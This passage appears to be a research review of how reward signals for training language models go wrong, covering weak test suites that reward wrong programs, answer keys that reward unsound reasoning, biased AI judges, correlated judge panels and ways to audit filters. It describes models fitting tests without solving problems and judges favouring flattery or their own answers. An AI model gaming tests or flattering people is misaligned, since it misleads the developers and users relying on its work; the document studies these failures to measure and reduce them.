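*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) tested how training is affected when wrong programs pass their tests. One group of small models trained on 250 programming tasks with the original tests, about three per task. Another group trained on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 training steps, the main model scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks with the larger test suite than with the original one. The untrained model already made the mistakes that the weak tests rewarded, and those mistakes did not become more common during training. The result may not hold for longer training or for models larger than these, which had at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

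*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly argues that post-training tolerates erroneous rewards from AI judges. However, it uses a stronger judge as its standard of comparison, and it acknowledges that agreement with that judge does not establish correctness.

Wrong fixes also get into datasets that developers have filtered with tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked examples that had passed their tests in two public training sets for coding agents. An AI review classified 6.9% of the examples from one set and 5.4% from the other as wrong. Some of these fit the tests without solving the problem. Asking a model to write better tests does not easily solve this, because 62% of the tests it wrote rejected the known correct fix.

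Checking answers against an answer key may still require a model, since the same mathematical answer can be written in many forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models trained specifically to compare answers had agreement rates below 90%, mainly because they rejected correct answers. A filter with this fault would remove correct answers written in unusual ways.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

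An answer key checks only the answer, but a student trained on whole solutions also learns from the reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, which an answer key rewards as much as sound ones. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears with no valid derivation. The researchers suspect that the model has often memorised the answer.

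On 32 questions chosen because a smaller model had solved them only by unsound reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Mang and colleagues then trained a small model with a judge that scored the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71% compared with training on final answers alone. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition, the model solved 62.6% of the problems soundly at least once, up from 26.7%.

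The drawback is that the rubric judge is itself a language model. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same problem with reward models that score individual reasoning steps, which can be biased and exploited in ways that a trustworthy answer check cannot. A proof checker avoids this problem for the formal part of a solution. However, *VeriLogic* (2026), which rewards models for proofs that pass a checker, notes that its checks do not verify every step written in ordinary language.

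Rewarding answers alone can also make the written reasoning less relevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, cutting the reasoning short made less difference to the model's answer after training than before. On 17, another model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding rewards for both the reasoning's effect on the answer and how well another model could work out the answer from it improved both without reducing accuracy. The second reward again required a model as judge, but that model only had to read an answer out of the reasoning, not rate the reasoning's quality.

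### Training a judge to ignore a feature

Most advice and conversation can't be checked against an answer key, so the alternative is to correct the judge. One method is to train it on *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ only in the biased feature. If one version adds a compliment, for example, a judge that scores only accuracy should give both the same score.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark and a training method. The benchmark covers 12 biases, including preferences for length, confident wording, citations and sycophancy. For most of them, a model rewrites a pair of answers to add the favored feature to the worse one and remove it from the better one. The *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

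Across 18 judges, the bias sensitivity rate ranged from about 10% to 42%. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs poorly predicted this rate. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 were both about 83% accurate on those pairs, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

For training, GPT-4o wrote extra bad answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed one of the biased features. The judge learned to rank the good answer above them. The table compares this method with ordinary training on preference data.

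| Judge | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench, a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 31.2% → 9.3% | 79.8% → 77.2% | 60.0% → 83.7% | 60.6% → 56.6% |
| Qwen reward model | 33.3% → 12.2% | 77.0% → 75.5% | 56.9% → 80.5% | 60.9% → 58.3% |
| Qwen AI judge | 20.7% → 10.8% | 73.1% → 72.1% | 64.9% → 77.4% | 53.4% → 49.7% |

Bias fell a lot and accuracy fell only slightly, although results on other general tests were mixed. But all three judges ended up more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones. A judge that had learned to ignore the features should do about equally well on both. These judges have probably learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, which works on this benchmark because most of the altered pairs have the feature in the worse answer.

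This could help against flattery, which developers usually want to reduce. It would be harmful for citations or formatting, because a filter might then discard good answers that use them. Testing the judge on pairs where the better answer has the feature would show whether it has overcorrected.

GPT-4o also checked its own training examples and discarded 11.9% of them. Zhou and colleagues report that a Qwen model agreed with these decisions 83.7% of the time, and conclude that self-confirmation had little practical effect. That is weak evidence, because a checker that approved every example would have agreed with GPT-4o 88.1% of the time.

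A reward model can also be trained to separate length from quality. One design gives the model two outputs, trains one to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, and then discards the first. A cruder correction subtracts a fixed amount per word. If a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words regardless of content, subtracting this amount lowers a 300-word answer by 0.4 points relative to a 100-word one, which cancels the advantage of padding. The correction has to be based on answers of similar quality. If longer answers in the data are also more complete, a penalty fitted to the overall trend will also lower scores for completeness.

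### Hiding who wrote an answer

Removing authorship labels is easy and prevents the score changes that Chae and colleagues measured, but a judge may still recognise its own style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to prevent this by replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

One test replaced words in answers with synonyms. It used multiple-choice questions about long passages and focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. The synonyms raised the share of correct verdicts from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2. Worse writing does not explain the result, because the synonyms had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy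 rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with the largest drop, 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.

Even after the change, Kimi K2 chose its own wrong answer about 68% of the time. Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style to judge by, the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

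Much of what remains may therefore be shared error instead of favouritism. As Roytburg and colleagues showed with their control, a judge that can't solve a problem often picks a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Rewording the answer can't fix that unless it also changes what the answer claims.

### Adding more judges

A panel of judges should cancel out individual mistakes if its members make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

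k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. On the main task, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question, other texts (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
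| Which explanation fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Using only the best judge from each family reduced the total on MNLI to 1.93 votes. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that pairing models from different families barely reduces false agreement. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more correlated. Except for one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a filter that required a unanimous verdict would let many errors through.

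The first three tasks used the majority view of 100 people as the standard, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But the effective number of votes was no higher on RewardBench, where the labels are more clear-cut. In an earlier proposal for panels, Pat Verga and colleagues (2024) reported that panels did better than single judges. Kohli attributes the difference to their comparing panels with the average judge, not the best one. A developer needs labelled examples to find the best judge, and judging by the table, these labels may be more useful than eight extra judges.

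A panel of judges is more useful against biases that its members don't share. If one of nine adds 0.4 points to its own answers, averaging the nine scores reduces the bonus to about 0.04. If all nine add 0.4 points for flattery, the average bonus is still 0.4.

### Auditing with few or no correct answers

Disagreement can reveal bad judges even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to tests with more than two possible verdicts. The method checks every possible answer key and raises an alarm if, under every key, at least one judge falls below a required level of accuracy.

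In principle such an alarm is never false, but it can't identify the bad judge or detect a mistake on which the judges agree. The paper's demonstration also appears to be wrong. It uses 25 comparisons with three possible verdicts and concludes that two graders can't both be more than 50% accurate on each kind of verdict. But an answer key with 6 wins for the first model, 16 for the second and 3 ties fits the published counts and makes both graders more than 60% accurate on each kind. Like the alarm, the complementary-claim check can't detect errors that two models make consistently.

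A small sample of expert labels can reveal shared errors. Suppose an AI judge marks 12% of 10,000 answers as flattering. Experts label a random sample of 200 and find flattery in 18%, while the judge marked 10% of the same sample. Adding the 8-point difference to the judge's overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

This method corrects the average but doesn't show which of the remaining 9,800 answers the judge got wrong, so it is better for auditing a dataset than for filtering one. Kohli also cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that such a correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

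### Checking a filter before training

A pipeline owner can use expert labels more directly, to predict what a filter will do to one bias. Take flattery as an example:

1. Define the bias narrowly enough for people to label it consistently, such as "praises the user or the question without a reason".
2. Draw one unselected answer to each of 1,000 prompts from the pipeline. Have people label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they find flattery in 200.
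3. Run the filter with the settings it will have in production. Suppose it keeps 60 of the 200 flattering answers (30%) and 160 of the other 800 (20%).
4. Divide the first rate by the second. The ratio is 1.5, so flattery should become more common. It will make up 60 of the 220 kept answers, or 27%, compared with 20% before.
5. Write down the prediction, then train one student on the selected answers and another on the same number of random ones.

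The sample has to be large enough to show which acceptance rate is higher. In this example, the gap between the rates is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7, so the direction is fairly certain. With the same rates in a sample of 100 answers, the margin would be about 22 points, and flattery could plausibly raise or lower the acceptance rate.

Best-of-N selection needs a slightly different test, because an answer's chance of winning depends on the other candidates. The owner can have people label the winner and one random candidate for each prompt, then compare how often the bias appears in each group. The test must use the same N as the real pipeline, since moving from 4 candidates to 64 can reverse the effect.

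If the predicted result is bad, the owner can change the judge, add an agreement penalty or mix in real data before paying for a training run.

Chuyifei Zhang ran a similar check before training, sampling 16 programs per task and counting those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They did not predict serious harm to the trained model, and the measured effect on new tasks was small. Checking acceptance rates likewise predicts what will be in the training data, but only the two students can show how much of it a model learns.

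If the student trained on the selected answers becomes the next generator, the owner should measure the acceptance rates again, because the new generator's flattery may be harder for the same judge to detect.
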